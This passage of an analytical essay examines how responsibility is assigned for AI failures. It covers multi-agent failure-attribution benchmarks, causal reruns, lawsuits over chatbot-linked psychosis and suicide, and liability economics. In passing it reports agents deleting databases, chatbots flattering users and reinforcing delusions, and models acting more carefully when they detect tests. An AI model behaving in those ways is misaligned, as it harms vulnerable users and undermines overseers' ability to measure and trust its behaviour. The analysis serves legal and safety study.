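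*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best early methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. More recent results show a similar gap. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, identified the right agent in about 60% of the benchmark's hand-crafted cases and the right step in about 7%. These cases involved 5.7 agents on average, so a random guess would find the right agent roughly a fifth of the time. The paper concludes that a program often identifies the right agent for the wrong reason.

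How well programs find errors depends heavily on the type of failure. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent cases from Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, because programs already find nearly all the errors in them. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes language models as performing poorly on failures by teams of agents.

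Part of the difficulty may be that the question asks for a single error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which is the but-for test. A failure can have several such errors, but the benchmark counts only the earliest as correct. For the deleted records, the answer would depend on whether the hosting firm had misplaced the backups before or after the deployer granted write access, not on which condition mattered more or is easier to fix. If two errors were each enough to cause the failure, as with the two fires, no step meets the definition.

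*AgentEval* (2026) tested a method that traced failures to the wrong step 28% of the time. In 41% of those mistakes, independent failures had come together at a single step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a program can score well just by learning where in a log the labeled errors usually occur. It therefore reports how much better a method does than a simple guess based on position.

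Who&When Pro has more reliable labels. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). The inserted error is certainly a but-for cause, because the same task had succeeded without it. But this method selects failures in which one error was enough to ruin an otherwise successful run. A program that does well on these failures may still do badly on those that required several weaknesses to coincide. *DeFA* (2026) also reports that even in Who&When Pro, some cases have more than one acceptable answer.

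The cause may also be a condition rather than a step in the log, such as a permission setting or a badly placed backup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to check the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent, by changing one of them at a time and seeing whether the failure remains. If the records don't isolate a cause, the investigator should leave the question open and state which observation is missing. The guide also recommends that a named person, not a program, decide any case that assigns responsibility to an organization.

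### Running a failure again

Investigators can test whether a condition was necessary for a failure by restoring the agent and its data to their state before the failure, changing that condition and running the job again. If an agent deleted records, for example, and the records survive when it runs with read-only access, then write access was necessary for the deletion. This test is more direct than the methods available to epidemiologists, who can only estimate from data on other people whether a condition was necessary for a patient's illness.

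Du and Chen have built a system called Audita around this idea. Every message between agents carries its sender's signature and refers to the messages that prompted it, so nobody can quietly alter the record afterward. The analysis has three main steps:

1. Audita sets aside any command that never took effect.
2. It searches for the smallest sets of remaining commands and omissions that made a difference to the outcome, and gives each participant a degree of responsibility, which is not a share.
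3. It runs the events again with each suspected cause removed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

When either of two commands would have been enough to cause the harm, Audita can identify both. It can also identify someone who failed to act, such as a supervisor who never ordered a machine to stop.

Du and Chen tested the system on a team of language models solving school mathematics problems. Several models worked on each problem, and another combined their answers. In 138 of 145 failures, the model that made the mistake and the model that combined the answers were joint causes. An ordinary AI judge names only one cause, so it would have missed one of the two in nearly every failure.

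This result depends on the duties that Du and Chen assigned. They gave the combining model a duty to apply a certain rule to the answers and counted its failure to do so as a cause. When they changed only the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. They also measured every method against a definition of responsibility much like Audita's. That similarity partly explains why Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for the AI judge.

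A different test has less of this problem. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents in a robot facility, none of which was anyone's fault. Audita named no culprit, but AI judges named one in every run, although their instructions explicitly allowed the answer "NONE". An investigator who gives a language model a log and asks who was responsible should expect to get a name even when no one was at fault.

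To rerun a job exactly, an investigator needs the same model version, random numbers and surroundings. The server must also run one job at a time, because handling several together can slightly change the arithmetic. Many companies reach their models over the internet and control none of these conditions, so they can only run the job many times and compare how often it fails. Audita also can't detect influences outside the recorded messages.

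Suppose the employee who asked the agent to clear up duplicates had worded the request vaguely. An investigator runs the job 200 times with the original wording, and the agent deletes the database in 30 runs, or 15%. With a clearer request, it does so in 6 of 200, or 3%. The relative risk is 5, so by the formula that courts use for population studies, the vague wording accounts for 80% of the deletions in the runs that used it. This is better evidence than most medical studies can provide, because the investigator chose which runs got the vague wording and kept everything else the same.

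But the reruns don't explain why the original job was among the 15% that went wrong. If the agent's choices involve chance and nobody saved the random numbers, the investigator is in much the same position as a psychiatrist with one patient.

### When no step was decisive

A failure may have no decisive step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three reasons why investigators can't say which agent caused a harm. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but hard to interpret. The third reason is diffuse causation, in which the harm came from the interaction of many actions that were each reasonable. Better records would not identify one responsible agent in that case, and investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

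For example, suppose a company has 12 purchasing agents, one for each department. Each may spend up to $12,000 a week, and the company's credit limit is $100,000. One week every agent spends $9,500. The total is $114,000, and the bank blocks the company's payments, including wages.

No agent broke a rule. If any one agent had bought nothing, the total would still have been $104,500, so no single agent's purchases were a but-for cause. If any two had bought nothing, the total would have been $95,000 and the bank would not have acted. An investigator therefore has to try removing agents in pairs to see what happened. Under the NESS test, every agent's spending is a cause, as with the seven polluters.

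This case fits the schizophrenia model much better than the deleted records do, and the model's mathematics is useful here too. Suppose each agent's weekly spending is independent of the others' and averages $8,000, with a standard deviation of $1,500. The total then averages $96,000, with a standard deviation of about $5,200, and has about a 22% chance of exceeding the limit in a given week. If every agent spends $500 less on average, that chance falls to about 3%.

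The assumption of independence matters as much as it does for safeguards. If all the agents use the same model and respond to the same news in the same way, their spending could rise and fall together. In the extreme case, the weekly risk would be about 29% even after the cut.

An investigator can recommend a change even when no single step was decisive. Nobody had compared the total with the credit limit before approving a purchase, and a program that did so would have prevented the problem. Reid and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance who is accountable for a system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a decisive actor afterward.

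### Counting the uses that caused no harm

Doctors can't rerun a patient's life with different genes or without an infection, but they have health registers and surveys that count healthy people as well as patients. Researchers need those counts to estimate the lifetime risk of schizophrenia at about 1%, place the threshold at 2.33, and calculate the four risks for smoking and asbestos. AI investigators mostly lack equivalent records.

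Public databases of AI incidents leave out the jobs that went well, so investigators can't calculate failure rates from them alone. Suppose a database lists 80 deletions by AI agents involving model A and 20 involving model B. If companies used model A for a million jobs and model B for 100,000, the rates are 0.8 and 2 deletions per 10,000 jobs. Model B is then two and a half times as risky, even though it accounts for fewer of the listed deletions.

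The failures in these databases are not a fair sample either. Reid and colleagues note that the databases mostly include harms that have become public, and miss the subtler failures that companies find in their own systems. Information about causes is also limited. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) labeled 41 incidents from the AI Incident Database in an early study, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, and assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each. That average doesn't establish that most AI failures have several causes, because analysts may list several when they can't tell which one operated. Outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and Pittaras and McGregor marked about half of all their labels, including those for a system's goals and methods, as only "potential".

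The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Mandatory reporting of this kind would improve the information about failures, but it wouldn't show how many similar jobs ended safely.

Investigators can get counts in controlled settings. OpenAI, for example, knew how many tasks were in the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. The 198 tasks that its models had never solved were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This is good evidence that impossible tasks were connected with the agents' behavior, although the agents may also have spent more time on them.

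Outside the laboratory, investigators could use a method from medicine that takes less work: the case-control study, in which researchers compare patients with a sample of healthy people instead of counting everyone. A developer could compare 100 jobs that ended in a deletion with a random sample of 400 similar jobs that didn't. If the agent had unnecessary write access in 90 of the deletions and 120 of the harmless jobs, the odds of a deletion would be 21 times as high with that access as without it. Because deletions are rare, the risk would be higher by nearly the same factor. The developer would have to keep records of harmless jobs long enough to sample them, and it currently has little reason to do so.

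## When the harm is itself psychiatric

In a growing number of lawsuits, the harm is a mental illness or a suicide that followed heavy use of a chatbot. Some of these people had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that usually involves delusions or hallucinations. For them the schizophrenia model is more than an analogy, because it describes illnesses of this kind. It fits suicide less well, because many people who die by suicide never had psychosis, and estimates of the heritability of schizophrenia don't apply to them.

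### Vulnerability and stress

Clinicians often explain psychosis with the stress-vulnerability model, proposed by the psychologists Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring in 1977. In this model, each person has a fairly stable level of vulnerability, which comes from genes, early development and experience. An episode begins when stress exceeds what someone that vulnerable can cope with, and it may end when the stress subsides, although the vulnerability remains. A very vulnerable person can become ill after an ordinary setback, while someone less vulnerable may get through a disaster without symptoms.

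Zubin and Spring's model resembles the liability-threshold model, since both combine a person's predisposition with their circumstances and include a threshold. But the genetic model, in its basic form, covers only whether someone is affected over a lifetime. Zubin and Spring's model is about episodes, so it is better suited to studying why someone became ill in a particular month. It is also much less exact, because stress and vulnerability have no agreed units and no formula turns them into a risk.

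*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the model to chatbots by treating intensive use as a new source of stress. A chatbot is available all night, so the user can lose sleep. It can take the place of friends who would have questioned a strange idea. It also tends to agree with the user's beliefs, whereas a therapist treating psychosis would gently test them.

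On this account, chatbot use is both a stressor and a cause of other stressors, which complicates any list of contributing conditions. If a user sleeps poorly for three weeks because of the chatbot and then has a breakdown, the poor sleep is a step between the chatbot and the illness, though a lawyer for the developer might present it as a rival cause.

Hudon and Stip suggest measuring hours of use, night-time use and emotional involvement, and testing whether these do more harm to people with past trauma, poor sleep or unusual beliefs. As with other exposures, a larger number of extra cases among vulnerable people would not be enough to show an interaction.

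### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence is individual cases, many from news reports. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's assignment. Within three weeks he was paranoid, unable to sleep and convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He later sued OpenAI.

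In a case that doctors documented more fully, a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, both of which can bring on psychosis without a chatbot.

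Pierre and colleagues report that she recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication and became ill again three months later. By then she had stopped the medication, restarted the stimulant and kept using chatbots heavily. Several conditions had changed together, so we can't tell from the relapse which of them mattered.

A Danish review of psychiatric records, which Olisaeloka and colleagues summarize, found 38 patients whose notes described harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These records are better evidence than news stories because clinicians wrote them during treatment. But these people were already psychiatric patients, and without a comparison group, the review can't show whether chatbot users got worse more often than others.

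Tests with simulated users provide firmer evidence, though about a narrower question. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight language models in 16 scripted conversations each, in which a user's delusion gradually developed. In about 40% of the 128 conversations, the model never intervened for safety, for example by suggesting professional help. Olisaeloka and colleagues also cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more than humans did. This is fairly good evidence that chatbots, at least those of 2025, often went along with false beliefs. But because nobody in a scripted conversation can become ill, the scripted tests don't measure how much harm the agreement does.

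The research literature is still small. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) includes 119 articles, but only seven are mainly about psychosis, and it describes that group as heavily conceptual. It also cites OpenAI's estimate, based on the company's own classifiers, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Even if the estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT.

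Case reports can't show whether chatbots raise the risk of psychosis. By one count, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At a typical estimate of 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people each year, about 17,000 of those users would become ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, there would be about 850 additional cases. A few dozen published cases are compatible with either no effect or a 5% increase.

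### Whether the illness drives the use

Emerging psychosis may also lead to heavier chatbot use. Someone who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends and develop an urgent interest in hidden meanings, which a chatbot will discuss at any hour. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse.

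Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, note that anxiety, depression and irritability usually appear two to four weeks before the more obvious symptoms of psychosis. If a user's chats suddenly multiply three weeks before a breakdown, the increase could be an early symptom of the illness rather than a cause of it.

Tong and colleagues distinguish four kinds of case, which existing reports can't reliably tell apart. They have different implications for a court:

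| What happened | The chatbot's role |
|---|---|
| A psychotic illness was developing anyway, and the chatbot supplied the theme of the delusions | Not a cause of the illness, though possibly of what the person did while ill |
| Stress from chatbot use set off psychosis in a vulnerable person | A cause, together with the vulnerability |
| The chatbot reinforced a fixed idea that fell short of psychosis | A cause of a stronger belief, but not of a psychotic illness |
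| The person had a mood disorder with psychosis, and the delusions involved AI | Unclear, because the mood disorder may have come first |

The first kind is familiar, because people with psychosis have incorporated new technology into their delusions for more than a century. Psychiatrists don't conclude that satellites caused a delusion just because it is about satellites.

Chat logs may help to separate these cases. A researcher studying cannabis and psychosis has to rely on what people remember about their use, but a chat log records the date of every message and shows whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea. If the user had already announced a mission to save the world before the chatbot agreed, the chatbot can't have started the delusion, although it may have strengthened it. But a log won't fully capture the first weeks of an illness, because nobody types out everything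 they experience.

### The eggshell skull rule

Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant who wrongfully injures someone is liable for the full injury, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If a careless cyclist knocks over a pedestrian with an unusually thin skull, the cyclist owes damages for the fractured skull, even if most people would have had only a bruise. Under the same rule, it is not a defense for a developer to argue that a healthy person would have come to no harm.

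American courts have applied the rule to schizophrenia. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was in her parents' car when a rented car crossed into its path. Nobody was physically injured, but she began to behave strangely within minutes, and doctors soon diagnosed schizophrenia. The trial judge treated the case as a choice between the crash having caused the illness and the girl already having it, and the jury found for the defendants. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that a jury could also find that the crash had triggered an illness to which the girl was predisposed, which would make the defendants liable.

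The rule covers only the extent of a harm, so the claimant must still prove that the defendant's conduct was wrongful and was a cause of the harm. For emotional harm without a physical injury, many American courts also ask whether a person of ordinary resilience would have suffered serious distress, though they tend to be less strict if the defendant knew of the victim's sensitivity. That exception could matter a great deal for chatbots, because users often tell them about their diagnoses and past crises. A court would have to decide whether a company counts as knowing what a user has told its software.

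If the claimant was already ill, the defendant normally pays only for making the illness worse. When jurors could not separate the old harm from the new, some states, including Colorado, have made the defendant pay for both.

The defendant can also argue that the claimant might have suffered the same harm eventually. In *Steinhauser*, the appeals court said that the girl's predisposition would not defeat her claim, but that the chance of her developing schizophrenia without the crash could reduce the damages. Genetic research can help estimate that chance. Suppose a court values a case of schizophrenia at $1 million and accepts that a chatbot set it off. If the claimant's sister has the illness, his lifetime risk was already about 10%, which might reduce the award to $900,000. If his identical twin has it, his risk was 38% to 48%, which might reduce the award to between $520,000 and $620,000.

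These figures are only a starting point. They are too high for a 50-year-old claimant, who has already lived through most of the risk period. But someone who became ill under mild stress was probably more vulnerable than the average sibling of a patient, so 10% may be too low for that person.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that theirs was the first such case against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family when he described his distress, and that his death was a predictable result of how OpenAI designed the chatbot.

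Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes OpenAI's answer, in which the company denies that ChatGPT caused the death and makes three arguments relevant to causation.

The first is that Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI denies responsibility for teen's suicide death* (2025), the company also pointed to medication and to people around him. This evidence would defeat the claim if it showed that he would have died at about the same time anyway. By itself, it shows only that he was vulnerable, which the eggshell skull rule covers. It may even help his parents argue that the danger was foreseeable, because OpenAI knows about his earlier suicidal thoughts from what he told the chatbot.

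OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, which is good evidence that some safeguards were working. Under the but-for test, though, the question is what would have happened if the chatbot had been reasonably safe throughout, so a jury would also have to consider its other replies.

OpenAI's third argument is misuse. Its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm, and TechSpot quotes the company's claim that Raine's improper use "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part". That wording leaves room for more than one cause. California uses pure comparative negligence, so a jury that accepted the argument only in part would reduce the damages, not eliminate them.

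A defendant in a suicide case can also argue that the death was the person's own decision. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal link, with exceptions such as cases where the defendant's wrongful act had caused a mental illness that led to the death. California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy doesn't affect this argument, which is about the user's autonomy.

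Other plaintiffs make similar claims. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a Superior Court of California judge grouped 12 suits for joint handling in February 2026. The lawyers who requested this had described eight of the suits. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concerned delusions or other psychiatric injuries in people who survived. All eight involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, when an update made the model excessively flattering. The plaintiffs blame a combination of features, including the chatbot's memory for personal details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability.

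Joint handling suits the question of whether GPT-4o flattered users too much, because the answer is the same for all 12 cases. It is less suited to deciding whether GPT-4o made the difference for a particular user, because that will depend on the person's history and messages. For this reason, the legal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will be decided on causation.

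Courts have given little guidance on that so far. The February order was procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled that related state cases would not resolve all the claims, but did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths. An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, survived a motion to dismiss, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could consider causation.

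In the murder-suicide, the eggshell skull rule would not help a claim for the mother's death, because the vulnerable person was her son, not her. Her estate would have to show that harm to other people was a foreseeable result of encouraging a user's paranoia.

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one of the latest suits. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, says that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them. He claims that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, so he doesn't need to prove that it caused his bipolar disorder. The dispute will be about how much worse it made his illness.

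### The suits by the states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states coordinated their suits and that the complaints share long identical passages. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The harms they list include encouraging delusions and assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it.

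These suits are based on consumer protection law, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all of the states' allegations may concern events before then.

To win penalties for a misleading claim about safety, a state has to show what OpenAI told the public and that this was misleading. It generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT made any particular resident ill. Evidence about rates of harm among users is hard to apply to one patient, but it is directly relevant to whether ChatGPT was as safe as OpenAI claimed. If a state wants compensation for individual residents, it will probably have to show that ChatGPT caused their illnesses.

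### Using the threshold model in these cases

An expert witness could use the threshold model to explain to a jury why a history of mental illness doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Two users can have the same conversations, and only the one who was already close to the threshold becomes ill. The vulnerability explains why this user was harmed when millions were not, but the chatbot can still have been necessary for the harm. The court in *Steinhauser* reached the same conclusion without the model, so a judge doesn't need it, but it may help jurors.

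They can't use the model to determine whether this user would have become ill without the chatbot, because nobody can measure one person's distance from the threshold or yet knows how far heavy chatbot use moves anyone along the scale. Population figures also disadvantage the most vulnerable claimants. Like the identical twin in the earlier example, these claimants can fail the doubling rule even if the product raised their risk the most. They need evidence about themselves, such as chat logs, medical records and testimony from people who knew them.

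A defendant might go further and cite the high heritability of schizophrenia as proof that genes were mainly to blame. But heritability is not a share of any one person's illness, and chatbots add another problem. Researchers using the standard model assume that genes and circumstances are independent. If some genes make people anxious or withdrawn, and such people then turn to chatbots that make them ill, a twin study would count the resulting illness as genetic. The heritability estimate would rise, and it would include part of the harm that chatbots had done. Existing estimates avoid this only because they come from people who became ill before chatbots were common, so they can't show how much chatbots matter now.

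If stresses add up, reducing any of them should prevent some episodes, so prevention doesn't require knowing what caused a particular user's episode. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend that chatbot companies detect very intensive use, prompt users to take breaks and sleep, and connect people in crisis with human help. A developer could test the first two by giving the prompts to a random half of its heavy users and comparing how many in each half later show signs of delusions. Illness that drives heavy use wouldn't bias the comparison, because random assignment would make the two groups about equally vulnerable at the start.

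## Where parties differ from genes

Unlike genes, companies have duties and change their behavior when they have to pay for harm, so a causal model borrowed from genetics leaves out much of what a court or regulator needs to know. Companies also keep changing their AI systems, and many of them use the same few AI models, which makes the mathematics of the genetic model harder to apply.

### Duty and fault

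The three conditions behind the deleted records were equally necessary, but that doesn't make the three companies equally to blame. Suppose the hosting firm had warned the software company in writing that its backups were in the same place as the live data and had offered separate storage for a small fee, but the software company had refused and given the agent write access against its own security policy. The location of the backups would still have been necessary for the loss, but the hosting firm would have done little or nothing wrong. If the hosting firm had instead advertised the backups as separate, much of the blame would move to it, even though the agent's command would have deleted the same files.

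Psychologists' accounts of blame allow for this. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model by Bertram Malle and others into a ranking. A party that didn't contribute to the harm has rank 0, and one that caused it intentionally has rank 4. The rank of a party that contributed unintentionally depends on whether it was obliged to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. It has rank 1 if neither was true, rank 2 if one was, and rank 3 if both were. In the version with the written warning, the employee who asked for the cleanup might have rank 1, the hosting firm rank 2 and the software company rank 3, although the loss wouldn't have happened without a contribution from each of them.

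The genetic template was never meant to measure blame, but it could still help establish causation. Asbestos cases already separate the two questions. Epidemiologists estimate the risk, and the court decides whether the employer was careless. If courts treat AI harms the same way, the size of a company's causal contribution will not determine how much it should pay.

Some early economists of law gave causation an even smaller role. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, describes Ronald Coase's view that an injurer and a victim are equally necessary for an accident, so a court can't use causation to choose between them. Guido Calabresi proposed treating the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply, as the legal cause. A court would then first decide who should pay and afterward call that party the cause.

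### What each company expects to pay

Suppose the three companies know that the deletion will happen unless one of them prevents it. The deployer could spend $400,000 on making the agent work only on a copy of the data. The developer and the hosting firm could each prevent the deletion too, but it would cost either of them $600,000. What they do depends on who would pay for the $900,000 loss:

| Who would pay for the loss | What happens | Total cost |
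|---|---|---|
| Each company, a third | Nobody acts | $900,000 |
| The deployer | The deployer prevents the loss | $400,000 |
| The developer | The developer prevents the loss | $600,000 |

With equal shares, each company expects to pay $300,000, which is less than any of the precautions costs. The equal split is also the Shapley value, so what is arguably the fairest division produces the worst result in the table. Making the wrong company pay for everything would waste $200,000 but would still be better. If the deletion were only 10% likely, the same reasoning would apply to precautions that cost a tenth as much.

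*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) is the starting point for the standard economic analysis of joint wrongdoing. Landes and Posner argue that when care by one party is enough to prevent the harm, only the cheapest avoider should take it. Dillbary explains that a court could arrange this by first holding both parties liable, then making the cheapest avoider reimburse the other.

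Ben-Shahar reports that Steven Shavell showed an injurer has the right incentive to be careful if it is liable for at least all the harm its care would have prevented. Each of the three companies could have prevented the whole $900,000 loss, so by this standard each should be liable for all of it. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson have proposed a rule of this kind, under which the state can keep whatever exceeds the victim's loss. The wholesaler would receive $900,000 and the state $1.8 million. Although the $2.7 million total made no sense as a division of the loss, it makes some sense as a deterrent. One drawback is that two companies might both take precautions when one would have been enough.

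### How a negligence rule changes the result

In the table, a company pays its share whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it can avoid paying by taking due care, and the court decides what due care requires. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) points out that a court can require no care from the parties for whom avoiding the harm costs more. The developer and the hosting firm could then do nothing without being negligent. The deployer would face the whole $900,000, so it would spend the $400,000.

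This works only if the court compares the companies. If it judged each one separately, it might find all three negligent, because each could have prevented a $900,000 loss for less than $900,000. If it then divided the damages equally, each company would again expect to pay $300,000, and none would act to prevent the loss.

A court could also charge the deployer for only its one-third causal share of the harm, even though the other two parties had done nothing wrong. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, show that a careless party then has too little incentive to be careful, because nobody pays for the rest of the harm. American juries usually avoid this problem by assigning percentages only to parties at fault.

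Kornhauser and Revesz use an example in which contributions add up. Two firms dump waste in the same landfill, and each additional unit does more damage than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the number of units. If each firm dumps five units, the damage is $100,000 and each owes $50,000. A sixth unit from one firm raises the damage to $121,000, but that firm's share rises by only $16,000 because the other firm's rises by $5,000. It will therefore dump the sixth unit if that is worth $18,000 to it, even though the unit does $21,000 of damage. Under a negligence rule with a limit of five units and joint and several liability, it would owe the full $21,000 and would stop at five.

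The cheapest avoider is often the party that breached a duty, but it can also be the victim. If the wholesaler could have kept its own copy of the records for $5,000, a court that considered only cost would require no care from anyone else and leave the wholesaler with the loss. Many people would find that unfair if the software company had broken its own security policy.

### When the costs are unknown

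Companies rarely know what prevention would cost one another. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study two parties, either of which could prevent an accident, and each of which knows only its own cost. Suppose a deployer and a hosting firm are in this position, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $900,000. Their formulas then give the following results, where the average total cost includes both precautions and losses:

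| Rule | A company takes care if its cost is at most | Chance that neither does | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays half of the loss | $300,000 | 44% | $500,000 |
| The company with the lower cost pays for the loss | $344,000 | 38% | $475,000 |
| A regulator fines any company that takes no care $450,000 | $450,000 | 25% | $450,000 |

Holding liable the company that could have prevented the harm at lower cost works less well when the companies don't know each other's costs. Each can hope that the other will act, or that the other's cost will turn out to be lower. A company that takes care also protects the other from liability and gets nothing in return for doing so. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety". A fine avoids the problem because a careless company has to pay it even if the other company prevents the loss. But they are describing an ideal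 regulator, and they acknowledge that companies can capture real ones.

In this example, announcing in advance that one company must pay for everything would work as well as the fine. It would also prevent every loss, though sometimes at a high price. *Sharing Residual Liability* finds, however, that equal sharing may be the best rule under certain conditions, one of which is that the parties are similarly good at avoiding the risk.

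The cheapest avoider may also be unable to pay. If the deployer has only $250,000, it can't lose more than that, so it won't spend $400,000 on prevention even if the law makes it liable for everything. Kornhauser and Revesz show that joint and several liability can spread this problem to a second firm. If that firm has to cover the first one's share, the damages may ruin it even if it is careful, so it stops taking care, though it might have been careful if it had owed only its own share. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests looking at both a party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it.

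The evidence on how real parties respond is more mixed than these examples suggest. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied accidental deaths in the United States between 1981 and 2004, excluding car accidents and drug overdoses. Deaths fell after states restricted joint and several liability, which suggests that people took more care, although an earlier study had found no significant effect. In theory, restricting it could raise or lower deaths, depending partly on whether one party's care is enough, as with the deleted records, or everyone has to be careful, as with mechanics who service the same airplane. A legislature should therefore be wary of choosing a rule for AI from an example with three companies and known costs.

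Contracts can make the legal shares matter less. With equal shares, the developer and the hosting firm could each pay the deployer $100,000 to take its $400,000 precaution. The deployer would then spend $200,000 and the others $100,000 each, instead of the $300,000 each would otherwise have owed. But the three have to notice the risk and agree in time. Contracts can also cancel the effect of a new rule. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable for accidents at the companies that use its AI changes nobody's investment in safety, because the developer raises its fees. That result may not hold where customers can easily switch to a safer and cheaper developer.

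### Thresholds that people move

People decide how easily an AI system can fail, whereas nobody chose the threshold for schizophrenia. A deployer can grant an agent a new permission in a minute, and a developer can replace a model overnight. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had chosen to test its models with reduced safeguards.

A model can also change without anyone training a new one from scratch. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for each answer.

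Past failure rates can mislead a court after a developer changes a safeguard. Suppose vague instructions add 0.5 to an agent's latent liability, as the exposure in the schizophrenia example did for the general population, and raise the rate of deletions from 1.0% to 3.4%. Vague instructions then account for 71% of the deletions that follow them. The developer then loosens a safeguard, which moves the threshold from 2.33 to 1.0. The rates rise to 16% with clear instructions and 31% with vague ones, so the relative risk falls from 3.4 to 1.9 and the share of deletions due to vague instructions falls to 49%, even though vague wording still adds 0.5. A claimant who would have met the doubling rule before the update now narrowly fails it, but an expert who used the old figures would tell the court that the claimant meets it.

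A failure rate measured in tests can also be wrong when nobody has changed anything. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If an agent is more careful during a test, its failure rate there will underestimate how often it fails for a deployer.

Geneticists and epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem, since the causes of ulcers and tuberculosis also vary in importance between populations. They state when and where an estimate applies, and they repeat the study. Investigators of AI failures can do the same much faster by rerunning jobs on the old and new versions. The threshold model could also help them. If vague wording adds the same amount under both versions, an investigator who measured the new rate of 16% for clear instructions could predict the 31% for vague ones. Using the relative risk from before the update, the investigator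 would have predicted 54%.

The remaining difference is responsibility. An AI system's threshold usually moves because somebody changed it, and an investigator can ask who that was, what they knew and whether they tested the change.

### One model in many products

The bell curve is a reasonable choice in genetics because the sum of many small, largely independent contributions tends to follow one. The contributions to AI failures often don't fit that description. One developer's model may run in thousands of products, and any flaw in it appears in all of them at once.

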